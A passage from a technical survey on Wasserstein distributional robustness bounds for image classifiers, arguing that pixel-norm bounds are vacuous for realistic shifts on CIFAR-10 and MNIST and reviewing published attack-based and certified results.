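| The same noise, 224 × 224 colour image | about 4.6 |
| Reducing the blue values by 7% | up to 17 |
| Thin fog that mixes in 10% white | up to 26 |
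| Horizontal blur that averages three neighbouring pixels | up to 170 |
| Moving the picture sideways by one pixel | up to 255 |

The larger values require a bright blue pixel, a black pixel, or a thin line or sharp edge in black and white. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change, so noise that looks the same has a larger norm on a larger image. The L2 norm of noise also grows with image size. For noise of one grey level, it is typically 0.22 on the small image and 1.5 on the large one.

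Even the mildest of these changes are large compared with the shift at which the bound reaches 1. Sensor noise of one grey level is hardly visible, but its average L∞ size is 3.7 grey levels, which is more than enough for the bound to reach 1 for the ordinary ResNet-18. In the log-normal example, the same noise gives a bound of 44%. Thin fog changes images with dark areas by more than that example's mean distance of 14 grey levels. The adversarially trained MNIST network has a larger mean distance, more than 70 grey levels, but blurring the strokes can change an image by more than that too.

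A new dataset usually contains new photographs instead of altered copies of old ones, so the optimal transport plan must pair each new image with an old image of the same class. Even the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than 50 grey levels apart. If the nearest available image of the same class is typically at least half that far away, two CIFAR-10 datasets are at least 25 grey levels apart, about seven times the mean attack distance of the ordinary ResNet-18. Distances are larger on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Two handwritten digits rarely cover exactly the same pixels, so the L∞ distance between them is usually close to 1. This is above the limit of 0.55, so the bound is 1 for any useful classifier, no matter how robust it is.

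The bound is also vacuous for two random samples from the same population, where there is no shift. A fixed classifier's error rates on two samples of 10,000 images would typically differ by less than a percentage point, but a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain both samples gives a bound of 100%. If the samples contain even slightly different numbers of trucks, the distance between them is infinite, because a transport plan cannot change a label.

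This distance between samples also makes the sampling error of the reference distribution large. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a guarantee with the same slow rate as in the previous section, N^(−1/n) for N images with n values each. A test set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore improves the guarantee by only 0.3% compared with a single image.

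Learning the radius from data can remove slack from a theoretical formula, but the radius must still be at least as large as the true sampling error. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a guarantee for radii that a model predicts from features of the dataset. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − β if the predicted radius covers the sampling error with that probability. For images, the correction to the curve of distances to failure remains the better choice.

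### The argument that the bounds are vacuous for real shifts

These sizes support an argument with three premises:

1. Most realistic shifts move images by several grey levels or more on average.
2. Classifiers of natural photographs have many inputs within a few grey levels of failure.
3. The worst distribution in the ball can spend the whole budget on those inputs and move each one straight to its nearest failure.

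The bound is therefore 1, or far above the ordinary error rate, for most shifts that matter in practice. Given the measurements above, the argument is sound for pixel norms and current networks. Each objection to it changes one of the premises.

Robust training targets the second premise. It works well on MNIST, where adversarial training more than doubled the budget at which the convolutional network's bound reaches 1. On CIFAR-10 it also increases the distances, but not by enough. At a budget of 3.6 grey levels, practically every image fails on the ordinary ResNet-18. The attack results show that at least 58% fail on the PGD-trained version, which is still far too many for most uses.

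Networks built to be certifiable have the same difficulty in L2. LipNeXt's certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 imply that at most 19% of images fail at an L2 budget of 0.001 and at most 25% at 0.01, compared with an ordinary error rate of 7.3%. Sensor noise of one grey level corresponds to a budget of 0.22, where the bound is 83%.

A second objection is that the ball allows unrealistic movements. Its limit applies only to the average, so a few images may move very far. We can add a cap c on the movement of any single image. The greedy rule still takes the nearest inputs first, but it must stop at distance c, so the worst-case failure probability becomes

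the smaller of V(B) and G(c)

where G(c) is the share of inputs within c of failure. The bound can then no longer reach 1 unless every input is within c of failure. In the log-normal example, a cap of 8 grey levels lowers the bound at a budget of 0.01 from 33% to 18%. At a budget of 0.001 it changes nothing, because the worst distribution moves no image farther than 5.7 grey levels anyway.

With a large budget, the capped bound is one minus the robust accuracy at radius c, so it has the same limits as ordinary robustness tests. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 and a cap of 8 grey levels, the bound is at least 58%. The bound also applies only if the shift changes no image by more than c. Kumar and colleagues note that changes in lighting and weather vary with time and place, so a fixed limit for every image may be hard to justify. Many of the changes in the table exceed 8 grey levels.

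The third objection is to how the bound measures movement. Pixel norms treat a small change in colour balance as a large movement, although it barely alters what the picture shows. One could instead measure movement in the features of the network's last hidden layer. The final layer is linear, so the distance to failure in feature space is exactly the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. There would then be no gap between the upper bounds from attacks and the lower bounds from verification.

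However, such a bound covers only shifts that are small in feature space. An adversarial change can be tiny in pixels and large in features, so a small pixel shift may exceed the budget. Checking this requires measuring how far the features move under the actual shift, and new data could still move them farther. The sampling problem also remains, since the factor N^(−1/n) is 0.98 with 512 features and 10,000 images.

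Kumar and colleagues use a more restricted distance, which measures the strength of a particular transformation. For colour shifts, they multiply each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to its own exponent, then rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. The distance between two images is the L2 norm of the three exponents, or infinity if no colour shift turns one image into the other. Lowering the blue exponent by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, however many pixels change. A Wasserstein ball of reasonable radius can therefore cover colour shifts, but it contains no noise, blur or new photographs.

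### Natural shifts seldom aim at the nearest failure

There is also a reply to the third premise. A Wasserstein ball includes the most harmful shift of a given size, but there is no reason to expect natural shifts to move images towards their nearest failures. In high dimensions the difference can be huge. In the earlier example, noise with a typical length of 5 crosses a flat boundary at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image fewer than two times in 100 million. This noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 23 grey levels per value. If every test image had such a boundary, the noise would be a shift of ten times the mean distance to failure. The Wasserstein bound would then be 100%, while the actual failure rate would be below two in 100 million.

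Real boundaries are more complicated than a single flat surface. Natural shifts such as fog and blur also differ from random noise because they change many pixels in a coordinated way, and a network may be sensitive to those changes. So the reply shows that a vacuous bound is no evidence that natural shifts are harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Finding the failure rate under a particular shift requires testing the network on images with that shift.

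Kumar and colleagues tested their undefended networks under random colour, hue and brightness changes because natural transformations are not adversarial. They add that an attacker who searched for the worst change could lower the accuracy further. When someone chooses the shift deliberately, that reason for testing random changes no longer holds, and the Wasserstein bound describes the right threat.

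### Published bounds for neural networks

Most published figures, like those of Le and colleagues in the previous section, come from attacks, so they are lower limits on the worst-case failure probability. Bai and colleagues tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench at order 2, which is less severe because it penalizes large movements more. The table gives the networks' average accuracies.

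| Norm and budget | AutoAttack, same limit for every image | Order-2 attack, standard loss | Order-2 attack, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| L2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The worst-case failure probabilities at order 2 are therefore at least 54.5% in L∞ and 38.3% in L2, on average over these networks. The middle column shows that a weak attack can understate these probabilities. An order-2 ball contains every shift that moves each image by no more than the budget, so a good order-2 attack should do at least as much damage as AutoAttack. The order-2 attack with the standard loss did less because it used budget on images that the network already got wrong. The modified loss is zero for those images, which leaves more budget for the others.

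The same paper derives a fast estimate of the accuracy that remains after a shift. To estimate the fraction of accuracy lost, it computes how quickly the average loss rises with the budget and divides the rise by the difference between the average loss on misclassified images and the average loss on all images. For 100 images on a ResNet-18, the calculation took half a second, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But the formula is valid only in the limit of small budgets. With a fixed limit of 8/255 for every image, the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under attack for some networks, so the formula is useful as an estimate but does not certify accuracy.

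Training against Wasserstein shifts can improve these results. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five pretrained RobustBench networks for up to 20 more epochs against order-2 attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under these attacks improved, while accuracy under fixed-radius attacks stayed about the same. The gains were smaller for networks originally trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images. The evaluation again relied on attacks, so it doesn't certify the improvement.

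Kumar and colleagues do provide certified upper bounds, for a classifier that adds random noise to its input. Unlike randomized smoothing, it uses a single noisy copy of each image instead of a majority vote. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and costs in L2, the proof has three steps:

1. Moving an image by a distance s also moves the centre of its noise. The probability of any event under the two noise distributions differs by at most erf(s/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function.
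2. The probability that the classifier labels the noisy image correctly therefore changes by at most this amount.
3. The function is concave in s, so if the average movement is at most B, the average change is at most erf(B/(2√2σ)).

The worst-case failure probability is at most the randomized classifier's ordinary error rate plus erf(B/(2√2σ)). Computing this bound doesn't require distances for individual images. With σ = 0.5, a budget B of 0.01 adds 0.8 percentage points and a budget of 0.1 adds 8. Sensor noise of one grey level on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a budget of 0.22, which adds 17 points. A larger σ reduces the added term but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

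Kumar and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. In L2, the certified accuracy was far above an undefended network's accuracy under Carlini-Wagner attacks with the same average budget. They call the certificates non-vacuous, which is reasonable for small budgets, but the comparison is between two different classifiers.

The strongest results are for cost functions that match a particular transformation. A classifier that sees one randomly chosen colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts at every budget. For hue shifts, which rotate all the colours of an image by the same angle, certified accuracy was also the same at every budget, because the classifier applies a random rotation that makes all starting hues equivalent. Each guarantee covers only its own transformation. Kumar and colleagues leave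 weather patterns and facial expressions to future work, since preset cost functions like theirs may not describe such changes well.
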